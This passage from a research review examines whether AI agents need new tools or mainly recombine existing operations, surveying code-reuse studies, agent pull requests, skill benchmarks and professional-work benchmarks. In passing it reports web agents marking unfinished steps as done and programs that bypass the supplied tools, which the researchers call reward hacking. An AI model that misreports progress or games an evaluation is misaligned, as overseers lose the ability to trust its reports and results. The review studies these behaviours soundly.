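| Commit, compared line by line | Martinez and colleagues; Barr and colleagues | 3–17%; 10% contain only existing lines | Yes |
| Whole file | Jahanshahi and colleagues | 6.9% of file versions copied elsewhere | Yes, the original came first |

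The rows come from different corpora and count different things, so small differences between them mean little. The decline within Gabel and Su's rows is much more reliable, because those rows differ only in the length of the run. Most of the decline happens between one line and six. Many functions are longer than six lines, so a typical function is probably new text made of familiar lines.

The higher figures for functions and files do not contradict this, because people copy functions and files on purpose to avoid writing long pieces of code again. Independent programmers are very unlikely to write the same 20 lines by chance, but long matches can still be common because copying a 2,000-line file takes only a second.

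All of these figures also leave out a large amount of reuse. When a program calls a library, it uses thousands of lines that someone else wrote, but the repository contains only the line that makes the call. A project's files consist largely of code that its programmers could not get from a library, or didn't think to. A project can therefore have little repeated code and still get a very high share of its functionality from reused code. Better libraries could even lower the measured share of repeated code by removing the most repetitive code from the files.

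### Why familiar lines can still make a new program

Suppose the first line of a payment program checks that an invoice is unpaid, the second sends the money and the third marks the invoice as paid. If a programmer moves the check to the end, the program will pay some invoices twice. Both versions contain the same three lines, so the test used by Martinez and colleagues would classify both as old if those lines had appeared before.

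Martinez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the fragments in a commit may come from unrelated places or appear in a different order. In their data, the history of Log4j, a Java tool for recording what programs do, contained 43,313 different lines, so there are about 2.3 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fill ten lines. Even a programmer who knew the right ten lines could put them in about 3.6 million different orders. Martinez and colleagues point out that there are fewer distinct tokens than lines (14,294 for Log4j) and that tokens are enough to build more of the commits, but building from tokens makes the number of combinations far greater.

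Barr and colleagues searched existing code for the pieces of finished commits, so programmers had already worked out how to fit those pieces together. The pieces they found were also mostly one or two lines long. Of the matches, 57% were single lines, and 72% of the longer blocks that matched a single place in the existing code were two lines long.

GenProg, an early tool for automatic bug repair, had to automate that work. It tries to fix a program by rearranging statements from elsewhere in the same program, so both groups wanted to know how often the pieces of a fix already exist. Its success on real bugs shows that recombination is sometimes enough. But when Barr's group let it rearrange pieces smaller than a line, in a test on hundreds of small faulty programs, the search almost always stalled within a few rounds. This is the search problem described in the theory section, in a case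 where every primitive was available.

Treating every new arrangement as an invention would be just as wrong, because long strings are nearly always new, even when they express something ordinary. Gabel and Su expected a sentence in their own paper to be unique in the history of English, and the same is true of most sentences of that length.

These studies therefore support only part of the claim that most work requires nothing beyond combining existing pieces. They show that programmers build most software from very common small pieces, and that combinations longer than a few lines usually haven't been written before in the same form. They can't show how many of those combinations took real thought. A developer may write a new 30-line function in a few minutes or spend a week on it, and the two can look much the same in a comparison of tokens.

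### Code written by agents

All of the studies in the table used code written before AI agents were common, and more recent work does not appear to repeat their measurements on agent-written code. The recent work instead provides evidence on duplication, libraries and review, mostly from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The main source is the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), built from 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Developers have since moved to much stronger models, so results from this dataset may not describe current agents.

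The closest thing in these data to an addition to the toolset is a new dependency, an outside library that a project declares it needs. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by agents in four programming languages. Of these, 29.5% imported at least one library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. The other 98.7% could be completed with libraries the project had already declared or code the agent wrote itself.

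The 1.3% figure is probably too low. In TypeScript, where programmers routinely add small packages, Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 pull requests. Those nine added 95 dependencies, an average of more than ten each, which suggests that the method mostly detected new projects and may have missed single additions to existing dependency lists. The rate was 6.1% in C# and 2.8% in Python. The study has no human comparison, and they suggest that agents may avoid new packages simply because they have trouble installing them.

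Even a new dependency is rarely a new effect primitive. The most common additions in TypeScript and C# were tools for testing, formatting or building code. In Python they included Requests, which fetches web pages, and a library for calling OpenAI's models. Python can fetch web pages without Requests, and a program can call OpenAI's service without the library. The program does need an account key, but a study of dependency lists would not detect a new key.

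Agents also seem to write code that their project already contains. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people on 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project for building AI agents. They used a language model for code to convert each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. For each pull request, they recorded the highest similarity between a new function and an existing one, excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed. This score, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

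That gap is large but comes from one repository. The score also depends on the single closest match in each pull request, so a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a high score. This could matter because, in the sample used by *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), agents' pull requests contained more code than people's, and 39.9% of them served several purposes at once, compared with 12.2% of people's. Huang and colleagues, however, found that agents and people added similar numbers of lines per file in a wider set of Python projects, but they do not report how many functions each group added in crewAI.

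Combining several changes in one pull request can also distort a comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose 10% of single-purpose changes consist entirely of existing lines. If an agent combines two single-purpose changes in each pull request, and the two are independent, only 1% of its pull requests will consist entirely of existing lines. A comparison of whole pull requests would then make agents look more original than people who wrote the same code but submitted each change separately.

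Experiments can avoid these problems by giving every agent the same tasks. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 75 chains of five related programming tasks in real repositories. The best combination failed to call 24.3% of the existing functions that the reference solutions used. Some of those omissions may be legitimate, because a task can have more than one good solution. But by the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained a function that largely rebuilt the logic of an existing one, up from 13.8% after the first, while the share of tests passed hardly changed.

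This is partly because the agents read less of the relevant repository code over time, from 83.6% during the first task to 35.4% during the fifth. But every combination reused only 67% to 86% of the functions it had written in earlier tasks, even though it read nearly all of them. The library-learning systems described earlier also rarely called the routines they had saved.

Anyone who counts new functions will include these duplicates, even though the routines already existed. The amount of new code that agents write therefore overstates how often their work needs a new routine, possibly by a wide margin. The quick removal of agent code may be another sign of this. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones and found that developers removed the named elements added by agents after a median of three days, compared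 with 34 days for those added by people. The figures don't show why developers removed the code, which may have been wrong, temporary or redundant.

Reviewers' comments show much less of a difference between agents and people. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named something in the project outside the proposed change, such as a function the contributor could have used. Such comments were more common in larger repositories. Farrag found a similar pattern in people's pull requests, with no robust difference between the two groups. This doesn't rule out more duplication by agents, because reviewers can comment only on duplicates they notice. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers were, if anything, slightly more positive about agents' code than about people's.

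The older pattern seems to hold for agents in one respect, since their pull requests mostly use libraries the project already has. It is still unknown whether individual lines of their code repeat at the same rate as lines written by people. Agents probably reuse existing functions less than they could.

### What commit logs miss

A commit records the code that a programmer chose but usually includes little about the choice. Farrag gives an example from the software project Phoenix, where an agent wrote documentation for a function that evaluates data. A reviewer pointed out that another version of the function was more commonly used for large batches and deserved more emphasis. Nothing in the agent's text was new or wrong. The reviewer contributed by knowing which of two existing functions to recommend, and a measure of code novelty would not count that contribution.

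Larger design decisions are no easier to recover. Decisions about whether to split a program into separate services, or which data to store permanently, can determine years of later work but add few lines of code at first. Farrag cites a study by Paixao and colleagues which found that, when changes significantly altered a system's overall structure, developers discussed that effect in only about a third of cases. Reading the discussions as well as the code would therefore recover some of these decisions but miss many others.

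Most abandoned attempts are missing too, though pull requests preserve some. In Twist and Zhang's sample, maintainers had accepted 72.5% of the agents' proposals, and the others remained visible. But a programmer who tries four approaches on her own computer and saves only the fifth leaves no trace of the first four. This hides effort where a new method is most likely, since a technique that took weeks to find may end up as a dozen lines of familiar tokens. It also hides cases in which someone tries to invent something, fails and settles for a standard solution.

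For a question about economic value, the most serious gap in these studies is that none of them weights code by what it was worth to anyone. They count tokens, lines, commits or files, so long pieces of code often dominate the results whether or not they matter. In one of Gabel and Su's projects, a text editor, a program had generated over half of the source code, all of it for colouring text on the screen. Commit size doesn't measure value either. In the data of Barr and colleagues, the median bug fix added 11 lines and the median improvement 43, but a fix that stops an online shop from losing orders could easily be worth more than a hundred small improvements. Estimating the value of changes would require information from outside the repository, such as invoices, contracts or the cost of the failures that a fix prevented.

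## Experiments with toolsets, skill libraries and composed skills

Unlike code histories, experiments can test what an agent needs by keeping the task the same and changing only the tools and skills available. They show that agents often fail even when they have every operation they need, and that arranging the same operations better prevents many of those failures.

### Adding and removing tools

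The most direct test would compare a coding agent that has only a shell with the same agent plus special tools. The 2024 SWE-agent paper made this comparison and found that GPT-4 Turbo fixed more software bugs when it had purpose-built commands for viewing and editing files. That model is long out of date, and comparable tests of recent models are hard to find.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a looser comparison, running three models in two harnesses each. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what the model sees. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 36.0% in Google's harness and 33.8% in OpenHands, while GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% in OpenAI's and 51.5% in OpenHands. Each figure comes from 261 runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance. The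 choice of harness may have mattered so little because all of them let the model work in a terminal. The harnesses also differ in their prompts and much else, so even a clear gap would not isolate the effect of the tools.

Removing tools has a much larger effect on some tasks. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, tested one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 19 tasks with and without tools. It scored 69% with tools and 0% without them in a simulated hospital records system, and 56% with tools and 11% without them in a simulated shop. These tasks need effect primitives, since a model can't read a patient's record without a tool to retrieve it. But on seven of the other 17 tasks, the model did better without tools. For example, it answered 93% of questions about a table of penguins correctly in a single call without tools, against 72% with them.

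Kumar and colleagues also asked stronger models to write fixed programs for eight of the tasks. For three of them (planning meetings, planning trips and reasoning about NBA rules), some of the programs used neither the supplied tools nor a language model. The best of these programs scored 100%, while the workflows people had built from the supplied tools scored between 21% and 61%. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking because it bypasses the tools the designer intended. It also means that anyone who could write the right program didn't need those tools. But such shortcuts depend on regular inputs, and the researchers expect them to fail where the language is complex.

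### Fixed workflows and plans made on the fly

The main experiment by Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the same tools. In one, people wrote a workflow that called the tools in a fixed order. In the other, the model chose each call after reading the result of the last. The fixed workflows averaged 64% correct, against 56% for the model's own plans. The workflows scored higher on 12 of the 19 tasks and were cheaper on all of them, at an average of $0.70 per 100 examples against $1.66. The model often wrote calls incorrectly, which made them fail.

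This comparison sets a model against workflows that a team spent about six weeks building and tuning, and the cost per example leaves out that work. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) argues that studies should report such preparation separately from the cost of each task. The workflows saved just under one cent per example, so it would take about 52,000 examples to recover the cost of one $500 day of engineering, or fewer if the extra accuracy also had value. The planning agent also did slightly better in the simulated shop (56% against 52%), perhaps because the right next step there depends on what the customer says.

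Changing the plan can let an agent complete a task it had failed, even when a model writes the plan. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested web agents on 158 hard tasks and varied how they planned. At least one planning method completed 45 of them, including some that the agents had consistently failed without it, so those 45 tasks evidently needed no new browser action. The count overstates how well planning works, because a task counted as solved if any method solved it, and more attempts mean more chances. Plans that the agent wrote at the start and never revised gave more consistent results than plans it updated along the way, since agents that kept replanning often got stuck in loops or marked unfinished steps as done.

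Once a plan works, a developer can save it as a routine. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a production system that turns agents' proven runs into fixed workflows. In this system, work that an agent plans itself uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a fully fixed workflow uses none because ordinary software runs it.

### Saving successful tool sequences

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from saving routines for themselves. Most of its 126 tasks involve collecting the same information about several items, such as code repositories or dog breeds, and compiling the results. Each task has three to five items, with three to five tool calls per item. In the baseline condition, agents could call only the supplied tools. In the other, they could also save a successful sequence of calls as a short program and run it on the next item. Software checked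 that each program ran and did not return mostly empty fields.

When GPT-5.2 could save routines, it completed 114 tasks instead of 109, and it used 79% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed both with and without saved routines. Across all eight models, completed tasks rose from 764 of 1,008 (76%) to 822 (82%). The saved routines could only call the supplied tools, so this experiment tests the need for new routines, not new effects. Most of the benefit came from using fewer tokens on work that the agents could already do.

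Agents ran each saved routine 3.2 to 4.8 times on average, much more reuse than the library-learning systems described earlier achieved. However, Chen and colleagues designed the tasks to be repetitive. The average task has 3.7 items, so running a routine once per item in a single task would already produce about this much reuse.

Some of the routines transferred well. When Chen and colleagues gave routines written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to four models, including Claude itself, every model completed all eight test tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With routines written by MiniMax M2.1, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

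Allowing routines to call other routines made the results worse. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, and its token use more than doubled. Claude also used more tokens, but its success rate stayed at 96%. In one failed run, a routine that looked up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed. The routine that called it crashed on the empty field, and so did the one above that. Programmers prevent such failures by testing routines on unusual inputs before building on them, but the agents' routines had only passed a basic check.

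### Skills written by people and by models

SkillsBench tests agent skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts, on 87 tasks in areas from finance to natural science. An agent attempts each task with and without relevant skills, in the same container (an isolated computing environment) and graded by the same automatic tests. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

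Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write skills for each task. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

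The models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. The agents often didn't read these skills, so the result doesn't show that models write bad instructions. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues audited in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took effort away from the task. Some skills did contain mistakes stated as fact. In one, an instruction to treat a 3D scan as measured in millimetres put the calculated mass out by a factor of 1,000, although the benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading.

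Jiang and colleagues report a smaller average loss from model-written skills, 1.3 points, on an earlier version of the benchmark. The two figures don't show a decline over time, because the models differed and the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) documents.

SkillCraft's agents benefited from routines they had written themselves, which seems to contradict SkillsBench. The results probably differ because of when the agents wrote them. In SkillCraft, an agent saved a sequence of calls that had worked, then reused it on near-identical items. In SkillsBench, the agent was instructed to write a skill without solving the task, so it had to guess what would help. The curated skills also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues chose them from the top quarter on the team's own quality score. People may not have written all of those skills unaided,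 since the benchmark's checks for AI-written text covered the task instructions, and contributors could take skills from public repositories.

SkillsBench measures the need for routines and for knowledge of existing methods. On a task to identify flood risks from river measurements, agents passed 1.9% of runs without skills and 68.5% with them, mainly because the skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and gave the function calls to fit it. The method was already standard and the agents could already run the code, so they only needed to be told which method to use.

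More guidance does not always improve performance. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points on average, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked.

### Choosing skills and using them together

SkillsBench gives each agent a small set of skills that suit the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made this setup more realistic, first by letting agents decide which skills to load, then by mixing in irrelevant ones, and finally by making agents search through 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially, even when the right skills were still available.

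The order of the skills matters as well. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, give the example of finding which river stations in Michigan flooded during one week. The agent needs three skills from a library of 196: one to fetch flood thresholds, one to download water levels and one to compare them. There are about 7.4 million ways to pick three skills in order from that library. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to predict the sequence from the task description. Compared with having no skills, using the predicted skills raised the pass rate of GPT-5.2-Codex by 23.1 points and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 18.2, about as much as giving the agents the correct skills.

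Skills that suit a task can still contradict each other. For example, one spreadsheet skill may recommend a particular Python library while another allows only Python's standard library. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) combined five public skills for each of three benchmarks. On the spreadsheet benchmark, joining the skills' instructions end to end gave worse results than using no skills. The paper's system finds conflicting instructions and decides when each applies. It did better than having a model draft, criticise and revise a merged version (by 4.8 points on the spreadsheet tasks). Both methods started with the same skills, so the improvement came from how they were combined.

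### Unfamiliar environments

Training data contains many examples of helper functions, so agents that write them are doing something familiar. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) tests whether models can find a useful tool without that familiarity, using a puzzle with eight locked doors and a limit of 36 actions. Examining a door yields a part and the key to a random door. An agent that only collects keys needs about 30 actions on average. One of three possible pairs of parts combines into a machine that makes the right key for any door, and a competent player who builds it needs 18 to 21 actions. The parts and the machine have meaningless names that change in every episode, so a model can't recognise them from training.

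The puzzle separates three abilities that tests of tool use usually combine: recognising that a tool is possible, constructing it and using it efficiently. Five models each played eight episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine in seven episodes but opened all the doors in only three, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 built it in six and opened all the doors in six. Every model that built the machine used it, but between 22% and 43% of actions achieved nothing, such as making a key the agent already had, so the main weakness was inefficient use. Eight episodes per model are too few to rank the models reliably. There is also no separate score for recognition, so a model that never built the machine may not have realised it could, or may have tried the wrong pairs.

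The machine is more like a new routine than a new effect primitive, because an agent can open every door without it. It matters because the number of actions is limited, and routines likewise affect coverage only when steps are scarce. The designer also defined the machine in advance, so the puzzle tests whether an agent can discover it rather than invent it.

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in unfamiliar settings on a larger scale, using a set of game-like environments. The player gets a few basic actions and no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 7.8% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation's Greg Kamradt said Astra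 used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

OpenAI had changed two harness settings for Astra's run. It says the new settings better match real use and do not target the benchmark. The harness can have a large effect on scores. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The same model played the same games in both, so a lack of game actions can't explain the 30-point gap.

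Models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but eight months later they were solving its unfamiliar environments with the actions they had been given, without any new basic operation. This is strong evidence that composition can solve much more than an early failure suggests. ARC-AGI-3 provides no evidence about new effects, because its designers made every environment solvable with the actions provided.

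### Training models to compose

The experiments described above change an agent's tools or instructions. Others train the model itself, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. These experiments test whether a model that has learned two skills can combine them.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, examined this with mathematics problems generated from 40 templates. They trained small models of seven billion parameters on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested them on problems that differed from the training set in one of three ways:

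- **Exploratory** problems need the same skill at greater complexity, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
- **Compositional** problems need two skills that the model has practised only separately. For example, a model trained to find common factors of integers and to find the roots of polynomials has to find the common factor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative** problems look familiar but defeat the usual approach. A model that has learned to count words case by case may need to count all possible words and subtract the invalid ones.

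Training helped considerably with exploratory problems. On problems harder than those in training, accuracy rose by 53 points in logic puzzles but by only eight in geometry. On compositional problems, models usually became good at each skill separately but not much better at combining them. Accuracy on most transformative problems stayed near zero. In one case, involving matrix rank, training made a model worse at problems it had previously solved.

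Of these experiments, the transformative problems come closest to testing for new methods. But subtracting invalid cases is a standard technique that long predates the test, so the problems only show whether a model will abandon a practised approach for another known one. The results come from small models in 2025, and AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so these results don't establish a limit on what AI can do.

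In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the more optimistic conclusion that reinforcement learning can teach models new skills by composing old ones. They tested whether a model that knows f and g can learn to work out f(g(x)). The functions were invented transformations of strings of letters, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The project's Hugging Face page lists training sets at the first and second levels of composition and a test set at the eighth. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 functions and also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on combinations absent from training.

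Several later studies help to explain why OMEGA's results were so much worse. OMEGA trained its models on each skill separately and never on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. Larger models also improved, by 10 to 27 points.

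A model may not improve by practising combined problems if it has never seen one solved. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first studied worked examples and then practised chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had studied two-part examples improved at the longer chains, but those that had studied only single problems did not improve at all, even though they had the separate skills. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce, and a model that never completes a chain produces none.

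How well models combine skills also depends on the kind of combination. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems with untried combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before. The paper attributes the contrast with OMEGA to the fact that joining two pieces of simulation code often requires no new line of reasoning. As in OMEGA, the model still solved almost none of the problems that called for a qualitatively different solution. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models doing simple arithmetic learned to combine two calculations of similar size before they learned long, lopsided chains, and some lopsided forms stayed unreliable throughout.

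These experiments test whether a model can form new routines from skills it already has, and the answer depends heavily on what it has practised. None of them gives the model a new effect primitive. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training agents on complete multi-step tasks, because practice with individual tool calls may not teach them how to connect the calls.

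### When separately learned skills fail together

In the training experiments, a single model learns all the skills together. Developers would like to train skills separately and combine them later, as they do with software libraries. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers that change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. Each block taught a small language model one simple operation. One block moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swapped neighbouring digits, turning the result into 66747328. Other blocks edited names or totals in a record.

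The researchers told the models which skills to use and in what order, so the models did not have to choose them. No model averaged more than 7.6% accuracy when it had to apply two skills in a single call. When a model applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in a new call, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Two calls also involve more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

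Training skills together helped them work in combination, but mostly with the particular blocks they were trained with. Median accuracy on these combinations reached 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. The researchers then replaced each partner block with one that had learned the same operation independently. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate by itself, yet median accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Knowing what a learned skill does, and that it works by itself, was therefore not enough to predict whether it would work with another.

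Ordinary tool calls largely avoid this problem because each tool returns an explicit result the agent can pass to the next. Written instructions partly avoid it. When the researchers replaced the blocks with short documents, the largest model did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs of edits to different fields. But the edits still interfered with each other in all six pairs where their order affected the total. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the exact rates won't carry over to commercial agents. But the experiment shows that composition can fail even when an agent has every operation it needs, knows the correct order and can perform each step.

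### Whether composition is the bottleneck

SkillsBench provides the clearest evidence that missing tools are not the main problem on tasks of this kind. Its maintainers accepted a task only if a reference solution passed every test inside the container. Agents still failed about half of their runs with curated skills and two-thirds without them, though newer models would do better. Missing primitives could explain few if any of these failures.

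Only some of these failures are failures of composition in the strict sense. One agent chose the right formula for the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate, but used the wrong coordinates for the edge, and its answer was off by 8%. Another extracted formulas from a document correctly but also included the headings. In both cases, the agent had the right steps in a workable order and made a mistake within one of them. Li and colleagues did not classify all the failures this way, so the share caused by arranging steps poorly is unknown.

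Still, composition is a bottleneck. Agents did better without any new effect primitives when people set the order of the calls, when a trained model chose the sequence of skills, and when someone resolved contradictions between instructions. The bottleneck also seems to be shrinking quickly, since ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to solved within a year. When an agent fails at a task, it therefore makes sense to check whether a better plan, skill or model would solve the problem before adding a tool.

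### Tasks that benchmarks leave out

High scores in these experiments are much weaker evidence that fixed toolsets cover most valuable work, because the designers selected tasks that their toolsets could handle. SkillsBench requires each task to have a reference solution that works in its container, so its toolset covers all 87 tasks by design, whatever agents score. Chen and colleagues favoured services with stable connections and tasks within the models' ability. These choices are sensible for measuring skill, since a task that no agent can complete is little help in comparing agents, but they also exclude any task that would have shown a missing effect primitive.

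Suppose a firm has 1,000 jobs, and 600 of them need only files and a terminal. The other 400 involve phone calls, payments or site visits. A benchmark designer who wants automatic tests keeps only the 600. An agent that completes all of them scores 100%, although its toolset covers only 60% of the firm's jobs. If the other 400 jobs paid better, the toolset would cover an even smaller share of the work by value.

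SkillsBench also rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference, so its average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills would help with an ordinary mix of work. It kept 87 of 400 proposed tasks, but the 313 rejections don't show how many tasks needed new tools, because reviewers also rejected tasks for unrealistic data, faulty tests or AI-written instructions. To estimate how much valuable work existing tools can do, such a benchmark's designers would have to record how many proposals they rejected because the container lacked a necessary operation, and what that work was worth.

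## Benchmarks built from paid professional work

Some benchmarks use work that professionals have already completed for clients or employers, so their tasks are less artificial than those in most experiments. In one such benchmark, agents failed almost all of the freelance projects in 2025, but they have improved quickly since. Few of the published failures seem to have happened because the agent lacked an operation it needed. However, the benchmarks leave out much of the work where such failures would be most likely.

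### The Remote Labor Index

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the online marketplace Upwork, and bought samples of their past work. The researchers collected 550 projects from them and a few dozen from other sources, and kept 240 after several rounds of checking.

Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. An agent makes its own deliverable from the same brief and files. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues also tried grading with detailed checklists, but a deliverable could meet every item and still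 fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The failure groups described earlier, such as poor quality and incomplete work, come from evaluators' written comments in about 400 evaluations. Agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, childlike drawings made of basic shapes, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The groups describe flaws in the deliverables, not their causes. Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, particularly in architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the result or interacting with it.

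The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8% rate, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). The first published figure for Fable 5, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*, was 16.1%. It covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

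Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also lists 15.8% as the top score. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, seem to have no public results, so the index probably understates what current agents can do.

Part of the increase may come from more generous test conditions. In 2025, a computer-use agent had one hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. In July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. These conditions changed at the same time as the models, so we can't tell from the published figures how much the added software contributed.

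The July results allow a comparison between models that had the same applications. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, so GPT-5.5 failed at least 9.5% of the projects even though the applications were sufficient to complete them. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, but a budget isn't a primitive either.

### Length is a poor measure of novelty

A common summary of an AI model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can reliably complete. This measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that a skilled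 professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

This result is also a reason not to use a project's length as a measure of its novelty. If longer projects contained more new work, and new work caused agents to fail, agents should fail more often on longer projects. Many projects are long because they are repetitive. An illustrator needs far more time to draw 200 frames of an animation than to draw two, but she uses the same operations for both.

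The hours a project takes a person may not predict how many steps an agent needs either. If longer projects needed many more steps, mistakes should accumulate, as in the theory section's example, and agents should succeed less often unless they can correct most of their mistakes.

The flat result doesn't show that long projects contain nothing new. Different kinds of work take different amounts of time, so the success rate could fall with project length within animation or architecture without falling overall. Agents also fail most projects at every length, which makes a modest trend hard to detect.

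### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 professionals, who contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields, a list drawn mainly from US government data on occupations. The tasks range from simulating how plastic fills a mould to writing out an orchestral score from a recording. An agent works on a virtual machine with the relevant software installed. The benchmark then scores the output automatically, usually by comparing it with a hidden reference. Only 6.8% of the published task types rely on an AI judge.

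The public tasks fall into three tiers. Agents could already partly complete the 67 Near-Term tasks, the 55 Full-Spectrum tasks cover every field, and the 38 Last-Exam tasks are the hardest. The best combination of model and harness overall was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which passed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks. The mainstream combinations had an average pass rate below 1% on the Last-Exam tasks. Four of them passed one task each, and the rest passed none.

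The score on that tier is low partly because a pass requires full credit. GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 11.2% partial credit there but passed no tasks. The tier is also meant to hold tasks that most agents fail, so a pass rate near zero is weak evidence about professional work in general.

Newer models do much better on the public tasks. On the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9%, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. The closest earlier comparison is GPT-5.5 in Codex, which passed 24.0% across all three tiers, but the set of tasks has changed since. The change matters because Opus 5.5 scored lower, at 38.2%, on the 147 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the archived leaderboard that preceded v1.1.

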